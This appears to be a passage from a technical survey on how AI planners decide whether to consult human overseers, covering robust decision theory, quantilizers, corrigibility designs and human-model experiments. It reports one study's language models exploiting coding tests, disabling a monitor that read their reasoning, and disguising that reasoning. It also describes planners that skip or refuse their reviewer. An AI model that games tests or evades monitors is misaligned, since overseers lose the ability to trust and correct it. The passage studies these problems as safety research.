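Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that someone chooses this way exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms. Two of these set the theory apart from ordinary expected utility. *Certainty independence* requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome never changes which is better. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50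 instead of $30.

A stricter rule, which *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects to maximin, prefers one option to another only if the first is better under every distribution in the set. This rule often leaves options unranked. For example, if the payment reviewer's accuracy *r* could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, asking is better than acting when *r* is above 4/7 and worse when *r* is below it, so the rule doesn't rank the two.

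### Caution about the reviewer

Maximin does rank them. Suppose the planner knows that 80% of batches are sound and is unsure only about *r*. Regret here is relative to the best action at the true *r*.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| act | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.6 |
| ask | 1 | 6.6 | 1 | 1 |
| stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |

The maximin planner's caution about the overseer leads it to send the batch without asking them. It treats sending as safe because the average result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

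*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks asking, because trusting a coin-flipper gives a regret of 1, while ignoring a good reviewer gives a regret of 4.6. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their axioms support maximin but not this rule.

Now suppose the planner is also unsure how many batches are sound, and considers any share from 0.6 to 0.8 possible. The extreme cases are enough to find the worst values and the largest regrets:

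| | 60% sound, *r* = 0.5 | 60% sound, *r* = 0.9 | 80% sound, *r* = 0.5 | 80% sound, *r* = 0.9 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| act | −6 | −6 | 2 | 2 | −6 | 10.2 |
| ask | −3 | 4.2 | 1 | 6.6 | −3 | 3 |
| stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |

The maximin planner now drops every batch, while the minimax-regret planner still asks. But if *r* is the only uncertain quantity and could be as low as 0.2, asking has a maximum regret of 5.2, compared with 4.6 for acting, so the minimax-regret planner acts without asking. Whether a cautious planner consults its reviewer therefore depends on the possibilities it considers and the criterion it uses.

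### Robust decision processes

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended maximin to plans with many steps. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each combination of a state *s* and an action *a* has its own set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of possible distributions over the next state *s*′. The planner works backwards from the end with the *robust Bellman equation*:

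$$V_n(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r_n(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\big]$$

*V<sub>n</sub>*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s* at step *n*, and *r<sub>n</sub>* is the reward at that step. The equation describes an expectimax tree in which an imaginary adversary chooses the probabilities at every chance node before the outcome is drawn. This is ordinary expectimax when each set contains a single distribution, and the chance nodes become min nodes when each set contains every distribution.

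The extra caution can have modest drawbacks. In Iyengar's simulations, with sets that covered the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimated probabilities were right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few critical states. In a separate test with 500 states, the robust calculation took about twice as long. Nilim and El Ghaoui found in a path-planning example that even a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty gave a much better worst-case travel time.

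### Why the adversary needs a free hand

The equation is correct only if the ambiguity set is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state never limits its choices in others. Iyengar uses another urn to show how odd this assumption can be. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A rectangular model lets the adversary use one mix of blue and green for the announcement and a different mix for the final colour. The probability of red can then be anything from 1/9 to 1, although exactly a third of the balls are red.

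The same difficulty arises with overseers. A company may have one reviewer with one set of habits, but a rectangular model lets the adversary make her strict about one batch and lenient about the next, whichever does more harm. The planner then prepares for a reviewer worse than any real person. Iyengar advises considering how fast things change. Letting the adversary choose independently each time makes sense on a road network, where traffic has time to shift before a driver returns to the same junction, but less sense on a fast data network.

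Without rectangularity, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this with a classic puzzle, which asks whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home:

1. Turn each town into a state, and give a reward of 1 for each visit to the home town and 0 elsewhere.
2. Let the adversary choose where the traveller goes next, using only roads on the map. Require the probabilities of arriving at each town, added up over all the towns the traveller could come from, to equal 1.
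3. Under this requirement, the average journey home takes at most as many steps as there are towns.
4. The adversary can make every journey take exactly that long only if a complete tour exists.

Anyone who could calculate the worst-case reward would therefore know whether there is a tour. The requirement in step 2 links the choices in different towns, which rectangularity forbids. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026), if backward calculation gives the right value for every policy, there is always an equivalent problem with a rectangular set. Designers therefore can't keep the easy calculation and drop rectangularity entirely.

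A planner can weaken the adversary by using an *s-rectangular* set of models. The adversary then chooses the worst case separately for each state, but it has to choose for all actions in that state together, before it sees which action the planner takes. This lets the planner hedge by picking its action at random. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that these sets make the planner less conservative and typically lead to better performance.

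### When worst-case planning prevents learning

An adversary that can choose afresh at every step also makes experience useless. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the planner doesn't know which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and earns 2.37. A policy that uses the result of its first action to choose later ones earns 4.29. If the adversary could swap the actions between visits, that result wouldn't help the planner choose later, and the planner could guarantee only 2.37.

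A fixed overseer does not always solve this problem. Suppose the payment reviewer's accuracy is either 0.5 or 0.9 for all of the next 100 batches, and an audit follows each verdict. The planner could ask about ten batches and go on asking only if at least eight verdicts were right:

| Policy | Total at *r* = 0.5 | Total at *r* = 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| never ask | 200 | 200 | 460 |
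| always ask | 100 | 660 | 100 |
| ask about ten, then decide | 185 | 631 | 29 |

Under maximin, the planner never asks the reviewer, because in the worst case she answers at random and each request loses 1. The planner gives up a possible gain of 431 to avoid a possible loss of 15. Measured by regret, the test is much better than the other two options.

### What goes into the set

Designers often use data to choose the set of models that the planner guards against. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a confidence region, a set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability such as 95%. With at least that probability, the plan's true value is no lower than its worst-case value over the set.

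This makes the planner's decision depend on the length of the record. If the reviewer was right on 9 of 10 audited batches, a standard 95% interval for her accuracy starts at 0.555. Asking is worth 1.8 at that accuracy, so a maximin planner acts without asking. If she was right on 18 of 20, the same success rate, the interval starts at 0.683, asking is worth at least 3.6, and the planner asks. A planner that starts with the shorter record will never collect the longer one if it sees verdicts only when it asks.

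The guarantee also assumes that the form of the model is right, so planning for the worst parameter value does not protect against a wrong form. A planner that assumed a single accuracy for the lenient reviewer from earlier became nearly certain that asking her was worthwhile, although asking lost money on average. That planner would still ask her if it used maximin over its 95% range.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a softer boundary. Their adversary may use any distribution *p*, but it pays a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and the planner's best guess *p̂*:

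$$\min_p \big\{ E_p[u] + \theta\, D(p\,\|\,\hat p) \big\} = -\theta \ln E_{\hat p}\big[e^{-u/\theta}\big]$$

A small θ makes the penalty small and the planner cautious. Suppose the payment planner's best guess is that 80% of batches are sound and *r* is 0.9. At θ = 100, the value of acting falls from 2 to 0.62, but the value of asking falls only from 6.6 to 6.35. In this case, caution favours asking the reviewer. The adversary gains most by making faulty batches more common, and the reviewer stops most of those. Making her no more accurate than a coin flip would incur a penalty of 51 and reduce the planner's payoff by only 5.6. But the result depends on the best guess. A planner whose best guess was *r* = 0.5 would still prefer to act at θ = 100.

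### Trusting a model part of the time

Game researchers faced a similar choice between exploiting a model and guarding against its errors. A poker program that plays the best response to its model of an opponent wins a lot if the model is right, but may lose heavily if it isn't. A program that plays a Nash equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent but wins little from weak players.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. The method modifies the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise do whatever hurts the program most. The program then plays its equilibrium strategy for the modified game. This strategy is the best response to the model when *p* = 1 and an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* = 0.

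They prove that no strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response does. If one did, it would do better whenever the opponent followed the model. It would also do at least as well against the free opponent, who already does as much damage to the restricted Nash response as any opponent can. It would then earn more in the modified game, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

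They tested this in two-player Texas Hold'em against eight programs. The figures below are winnings per hand in thousandths of a small bet. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. They chose *p* so that the worst-case loss was about 100.

| Opponent modelled | Best response, against that opponent | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, against that opponent | Restricted response, average over all eight |
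|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

A near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so the restricted responses did almost as well in general play and won more from the opponents they modelled. Their winnings also fell less when the model was slightly wrong. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program. Against S1239, a best response to S1399 won 30% less than the best response to S1239, but for restricted responses the difference was only about 5%.

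Johanson and colleagues also built players that switched among four such strategies according to their results. Against two programs that had not been modelled for any of the strategies, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, and the player with best responses did poorly.

In the payment example, the planner needs only modest trust in its model to keep the reviewer involved. Suppose it gives probability *p* to its estimate of *r* = 0.9 and otherwise expects a reviewer who flips a coin. Asking is worth 6.6*p* + (1 − *p*), which is more than 2 if *p* is above about 0.18. If the share of sound batches could also fall to 0.6, the planner asks when *p* is above about 0.31 and stops otherwise.

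The poker results may not carry over to overseers, because a poker opponent gains from the program's losses. A reviewer usually wants the same outcome as the planner, so the worst case is much less likely. It still matters because the reviewer may be honestly confused or the planner may have misread her, and *p* controls how much weight it gets. The planner will also have less data, since Johanson and colleagues typically watched five million hands to model an opponent, and no reviewer will give that many verdicts.

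*Safe exploitation*, a method from Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, varies the amount of risk over time. The player may gamble on its model only with winnings from the opponent's earlier mistakes, so its expected total never falls below what an equilibrium strategy guarantees. The payment planner can't start this way because sending a batch earns exactly 2 on average, however good or bad the reviewer is, so it never builds up a surplus to risk. Its designer could provide a surplus as an allowance. An allowance of 10 would let the planner ask about ten batches even if the reviewer turned out to be a coin-flipper.

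### Sampling from what people already do

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative that doesn't require a list of models, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider acceptable, such as what human workers normally do. It ranks these actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. For any cost *c* that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to tell the planner about, it follows that

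$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Suppose human clerks submit 95% of batches for review, send 4% without asking and drop 1%. The reviewer is right 90% of the time, but the planner believes *r* is 0.5, so it ranks sending first. An ordinary planner would send every batch and earn 2. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 sends 40% of batches without asking and submits the rest, for an average of 4.8. At *q* = 0.5 it sends only 8% without asking and earns 6.2. The clerks' habit of asking limits the damage from the planner's error. With the right belief about *r*, the quantilizer would rank asking first and ask every time at either setting.

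The bound gets weaker as the planner tries to improve on people. The planner needs a *q* of about 0.001 to find an action that clerks take once in a thousand batches, and its hidden costs may then be a thousand times as high as the clerks'. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. With *q* = 0.5, a harmful sequence of ten steps can become 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) times as likely as it is among people. Ranking whole plans and sampling once limits the factor to 2, but designers then need a base distribution over whole plans, and a planner that stays this close to ordinary human plans will rarely do much better than people. The bound also assumes that costs don't depend on the planner's policy, which is false if reviewers become less careful in response to that policy.

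### Hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps maximin but changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent could observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments, which can fix some regularities and leave the rest open. The agent values each policy by how it performs in whichever environment in the set is worst for that policy.

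For example, one hypothesis might be that the payment reviewer always catches at least 90% of faulty batches and refuses at most 20% of sound ones. Her errors may follow any pattern within these limits, including one that depends on the hour or on her opinion of the planner. Asking is then worth at least 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 5.8, so the planner asks without needing to know the pattern. This offers a way around the grain of truth problem, in which the overseer's reasoning is too complex to appear on the planner's list, because a simple set can contain an environment that the planner could never describe exactly.

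The agent can hold many such hypotheses and give each a prior weight. If the true environment belongs to one of the sets and the agent can recover from its mistakes, then under suitable conditions it does about as well in the long run as if it had known from the start that this hypothesis was true. When the agent learns something, it has to keep track of what its policy would have earned if events had gone differently. Otherwise it might abandon a plan that was best when chosen.

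The truth still has to be in one of the sets, and a set large enough to be sure of containing it may guarantee very little. If the planner knows only that *r* is between 0.5 and 0.9, it sends every batch without asking, as before. However, the planner can consider a more precise hypothesis alongside the vague one. If it gives a weight of more than about 0.18 to the hypothesis that *r* is at least 0.9, and the rest to the vague one, asking becomes the better choice and the planner starts to learn which is right. But this again depends on a prior weight, and the long-run guarantee doesn't cover mistakes the agent can't recover from, such as a permanent shutdown.

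### Putting deference first

In all of these methods, whether the planner consults anyone depends on its beliefs. Carey's built-in compliance removed the planner's control over shutdown, and two later designs are meant to do the same through the planner's goals.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five goals: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. The safety goals are weighted heavily enough that no gain in the task can make up for a failure to defer. In a one-step game, the deference goal gives +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. If this goal had 100 times the weight of the payoffs, asking would score 200 points more than acting or stopping. The payoffs of a batch never differ by more than 40,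 so the planner would ask regardless of what it believed about the reviewer.

It would also ask when it shouldn't. When 30% of batches are faulty, asking the lenient reviewer loses 1.24 per batch, whereas dropping the batch would lose nothing. In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant that always asks earns 1, while the best plan earns 7/4. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do harm on average. He also proves that the design avoids this if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average, conditions that Carey and Everitt also require. This is a reasonable defence if designers can choose competent overseers, but it depends on the overseer instead of the planner's model.

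A further theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to goals that the assistant has learned imperfectly, but its conditions are hard to meet. It requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed an amount that grows with the discount factor. The weights can meet this requirement and stay in the required order only if the discount factor is below 0.1, which means a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. The accompanying guarantee of benefit to the human is useful only if the assistant's lowest expected payoff is at least as high as the highest possible payoff. The one-step result doesn't have these problems, so the design is much better suited to one-step planning than to planning over many steps.

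Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, builds short-sightedness in. The method turns almost any goal into one that accepts *updates*, which include both changes of goal and shutdown orders:

1. Give the planner a free option to refuse updates, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing them.
2. For each action, predict the long-run value under the original goal if the planner took that action and refused any update.
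3. Reward the planner for that prediction immediately, before it carries out the action, and set its discount factor to zero.
4. Add a small bonus δ for accepting updates.

If *a* is the action and *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) is the prediction in step 2, the new reward is

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a,\text{refuse}) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if the planner accepts updates}\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses them}\end{cases}$$

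The planner picks the same action as a planner that could never lose its goal, but it accepts the update. This would fix the earlier problem in which the payment planner stopped asking when five or more batches were left, because each refusal also shut it down for good. Suppose the shutdown counts as an update but the verdict on the batch does not. With five batches left, the new planner values asking at 33 and sending the first batch without asking at 28.4, so it asks. If the reviewer orders a shutdown, the planner shuts down.

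Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance until someone requests an update, provided that an action has the same effects whatever the planner's goal is. People may break this condition by treating a planner differently because it accepts correction, although Hudson expects them to cooperate with it more.

Hudson tested the idea with three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The instructions warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of tasks. As Hudson intended, the transformation made the models accept oversight of a bad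 goal without improving the goal itself.

It doesn't make a planner seek advice either. A payment planner that wrongly believes its reviewer decides by coin flip would still send the batch, because asking for a verdict is an ordinary action whose value depends on that belief. The planner also chooses its actions as if nobody will interrupt it. Suppose a payment has two parts and is worth +10 if both go out but −30 if the planner shuts down in between. With a 26% chance of a shutdown order between the two, starting the payment is worth −0.4 on average, but the planner values it at 10 and starts. Hudson suggests dealing with harmful shutdowns through the original goal. A penalty for leaving work unfinished wouldn't be enough, because the planner predicts outcomes as if it will refuse every shutdown. The designer would have to identify in advance which work is dangerous to interrupt and penalise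 starting it.

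## How well have planners' models of people held up in experiments?

A planner needs some model of how people behave, whether it learns about its overseers, guards against the worst case or treats its estimates as correct. Researchers have tested such models by pairing planners with real people or programs that imitate people, mostly in driving simulators and cooperative video games. Other researchers have measured how people decide whether to approve an AI agent's work.

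### Merging in front of a simulated driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared models of people in a driving simulation with no real participants. A robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. Its best move is to merge left in front of a simulated human driver, who will slow down to make room.

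One planner used a structured model that assumed drivers want to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions, and learned only how much weight the driver gave each aim. Another used a neural network that learned to predict the driver's actions directly. Both models started with data from a person driving alone.

When the simulated driver behaved as the structured model assumed, the planner using that model merged in front from the start, while the planner using the network waited for the driver to pass. Collecting more data as it drove didn't help the network planner, because it never tried to merge and so never saw anyone make room. The payment planner that sends every batch and never sees a verdict has the same problem. The network caught up only when Swamy and colleagues gave it data from a planner that already knew the best policy, and even then it needed about ten times as much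 data.

Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver. One version planned a single step ahead, one couldn't see cars in its blind spots, one panicked when a car came close behind, and one wanted to stay in front of the robot. The structured model did better at first in every case. With enough data the network matched it in most cases, but never outperformed it.

Part of this success was luck. The structured model wrongly predicted that the driver who wanted to stay in front would slow down, so the planner merged in front of this driver. With an accurate prediction it would not have merged, because merging wasn't worthwhile over the short distance it planned ahead. Merging was worthwhile over the whole run, so the planner earned a higher reward than it would have with an accurate prediction.

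The payment planner could benefit in the same way. The earlier reviewer has a 40% chance of being careful and a 60% chance of being confused. A planner that knows these odds but considers only the current batch sends two batches without asking and earns 4. If it wrongly puts the chance of a careful reviewer at 50%, it asks about the first batch and earns 4.53 on average.

Swamy and colleagues warn that a wrong model and a short horizon might interact badly in other settings, and they expect learned models to eventually outperform the alternatives if given enough of the right data. In an earlier version of their task, the robot came up behind a driver to make her move over, and almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. Good results are therefore weak evidence that a planner's model of people is correct.

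### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with real people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot, and serve the soup for a shared reward. Some agents had trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Another had trained with a human model, a program that had learned to imitate people. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen layout, then used about half to train this model and the rest to train a separate simulated human for testing.

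The agents that had trained with each other did very well together and much worse with the simulated human. In the user study, 60 people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall, doing best in three kitchens and about as well as the best other agent in the remaining two.

The agent trained with a human model had a smaller lead over the more rigid agents when paired with real people than with simulated humans. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people adapted to the rigid agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, those agents would go round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human model couldn't adapt like this, so the agent trained with it never learned to take advantage of people's ability to do so.

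The paper also explains why assuming a perfect partner is riskier than assuming a perfect opponent. In its competitive example, the planner expects a reward of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative example, the planner chooses a branch where it expects 8 but gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake. A planner that models its reviewer as a max node takes the same risk.

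Carroll and colleagues also tried explicit planning, but only with simulated partners in two kitchens. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but could get stuck in loops when its model was trained on different recordings of the same game.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used no recordings of people. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent to work well with all 96 versions. The separate training runs produced partners with different habits, and the unfinished versions stood in for less skilled people.

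In a study by Strouse and colleagues, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the new agent scored higher than teams with any of the others, including one trained with an imitation of human play, and participants preferred the new agent as a partner. Removing the untrained and half-trained versions of its training partners cut the new agent's average with a simulated human from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. The imitation model had less to learn from than it could have had, because the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of the data to train it.

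Training with many partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of variation those partners show, and all 96 of Strouse's training partners wanted the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse's method ignores this preference and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The paper recommends including training partners with unusual preferences. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent to handle a wider range of conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, that agent was the only one in the study to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human.

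### Errors that people repeat

The noisily rational model treats each error as a separate accident. Suppose someone takes the longer of two routes to work four days in a row. If the planner already knows that she wants to get there quickly, the model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose a model that allows for habits. It gives a probability to each whole policy π instead of to each separate choice:

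$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(J(\pi)/\beta)$$

*J*(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person with a bad policy will keep following it. The planner uses Bayes' rule to infer which policy the person is following.

Suppose a certain kind of sound batch is worth +10, and the payment reviewer either usually approves it (95% of the time) or usually refuses it (95% of the time). These habits are worth 9.5 and 0.5 per batch, so at β = 5 the planner starts out 86% sure that she usually approves. After two refusals, it is 98% sure that she usually refuses, and it predicts a third refusal with 94% probability. The ordinary noisily rational model would still predict approval with 88% probability.

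Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings from three of the kitchens that Carroll and colleagues had used. Even with the correct reward function, the noisily rational model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The new model, given less than three minutes of observations of a person, did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on far more data. As Laidlaw and Dragan point out, a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover an unknown reward from behaviour.

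There is less evidence that training with the new model produces better partners. Agents trained with it outscored agents trained with the noisily rational model, but Laidlaw and Dragan tested them only with a simulated human. Agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so it is unclear whether adapting to individual habits contributed to the gain. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a simpler change by letting β depend on the situation, which could represent a reviewer who is careful only in the morning.

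### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* made it possible to test an assistance-game planner with real people on a large task. The human sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer it. The assistant plans with Monte Carlo tree search, using a neural network to predict both the blueprint and the human's next action. The search treats the human's moves as chance nodes, with probabilities from the network.

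The network learns by practising with a model of a human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and measured how well each model predicted what those people did. The prediction error below is the average log loss on the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes |
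|---|---|---|
| seeks reward, roughly noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| seeks reward, using tree search | 6.85 | 100% |
| imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| imitates people, using tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| real people | – | 80% |

A model that gave equal probability to each of the more than 20,000 possible actions would have an error of about 10. The model that treated people as roughly noisily rational did worse. It built much faster than people do and gave very low probabilities to many of their actual moves.

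Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a session and it built too slowly. Adding tree search made it slightly worse at predicting the next action but much better at matching people's overall progress. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with all the other human models, this combination had produced the best assistants and the two reward-seeking models had produced the worst. For a planner that looks many steps ahead, a model's accuracy over a whole session can matter more than its accuracy on the next move.

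In the user study, 16 people each built a house under four conditions. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 for helpfulness, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When they corrected the assistant by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it often removed other wrong ones. However, the study compared ways of training an assistant rather than models of people, so the ranking of the human models still depends on simulated partners.

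These results help to explain why the structured model outperformed the network in the driving simulation, while structured models did badly in Overcooked and Minecraft. The simulated drivers mostly pursued the aims that the structured model listed, and the network lacked the data it needed. Real players in Overcooked and Minecraft departed from efficient play in ways that no list of aims captured. The best model in Minecraft combined an aim with data on how people pursue it.

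### Can language models predict people's choices?

Collecting recordings for every task is expensive. Language models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they might predict people's behaviour without new data.

Early tests gave mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave two OpenAI models people's age, gender, education and income and had them predict those people's choices between lotteries. The predictions were less accurate when the models worked in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) had models answer a survey about how accurate people judge information to be. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but often not their size. A planner needs the size because a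 small change in the probability of approval can change its best action.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models, including GPT-5, predicted a person's choices more accurately when given an earlier conversation with that person. The models were less reliable at reproducing the biases of the whole group. In one condition, the simulated results matched the human ones on only 58% of the choice problems.

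Training on behavioural data also improves predictions of what people will do. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on data that included 1.4 million human decisions. It predicted individuals up to 28.4% better, in relative terms, than leading general-purpose models, and its errors about the size of experimental effects were 82% to 94% smaller. This is strong evidence that general models fail to capture a lot of predictable behaviour. However, predicting answers in social science experiments differs from predicting how a reviewer will respond to an agent that is also adapting to her.

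In the test closest to oversight, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various imagined situations. A system that combined a language model with data from similar users predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9% without any of the person's earlier decisions, and a history of only one to four requests raised it by 10.8%. Accuracy reached 94.4% on cases where the system was highly confident, but limiting it to those cases left many others undecided.

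Wu and colleagues want the system to make such decisions for people so that they aren't constantly interrupted. That is reasonable when the question is what someone prefers, but it works less well when the overseer knows something the planner doesn't. A payment planner can't replace its reviewer with a prediction of her verdict, because a prediction based only on what the planner already knows adds no information about the batch. The planner would again earn 2 per batch, instead of the 6.6 it earns with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time.

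### How people review an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what reviewers catch. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. One silent defect made a billing program ignore refunds.

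Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Their confidence hardly varied, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the supplied checks, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. They tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

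To see what this range would mean for a planner, suppose 30% of payment batches are faulty and the reviewer approves every sound one. If she catches a share *c* of the faulty ones, asking her is worth 9*c* − 2, compared with 0 for dropping the batch.

| Catch rate taken from | *c* | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| hardest task | 8% | −1.28 |
| beginners | 17% | −0.50 |
| all silent defects | 39% | 1.55 |
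| advanced programmers | 57% | 3.14 |
| easiest task | 75% | 4.75 |

A planner that models only average performance would always ask its reviewer, even about kinds of fault she almost never notices. Asking how sure she is would hardly help. The time she takes would be more informative, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed.

These findings contradict several common models of people. Reviewers' success depends too much on the task for a single accuracy figure to describe it. The noisily rational model also fails if it assumes that reviewers know what they are approving. It predicts that people will reject work they know to be harmful at least half the time, whatever the value of β, but the participants let 61% of silent defects through because they didn't know about them. Confidence-aware planners, which look for behaviour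 that their models can't explain, may get little warning, because approval of faulty work can look the same as approval of sound work.

The results are also evidence against treating reviewers as a fixed probability distribution. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of this. Visible failures also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a planner that usually submits good work will make its reviewer less likely to notice its occasional defects.

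*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, provides similar evidence. How closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. When they decide whether to permit an action, they also consider whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A realistic human model would need to include at least some of these factors.

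### From games to real oversight

The game and reviewing experiments each cover half of the problem. In Overcooked and Minecraft, the agents had trained with models of humans, but their partners couldn't refuse a plan in advance or shut the agent down. In the coding study, people could reject the agent's work, but the agent didn't choose its actions by predicting what they would reject. An experiment that combined the two would have to let a planner decide when to ask for review, and use reviewers whose attention changes in response to what the planner submits.

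Real reviewers, who face higher stakes, could do better or worse than those in the laboratory. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more. But professional reviewers also handle larger and less familiar work, often under time pressure, and may face hundreds of requests instead of six. The catch rates from short Python tasks are therefore a poor guide to those in, say, a payments department. People can also check actively, miss a fault and remain confident. This finding is more likely to carry over, because it depends on faults that the available checks don't reveal, and those exist in most kinds of work.

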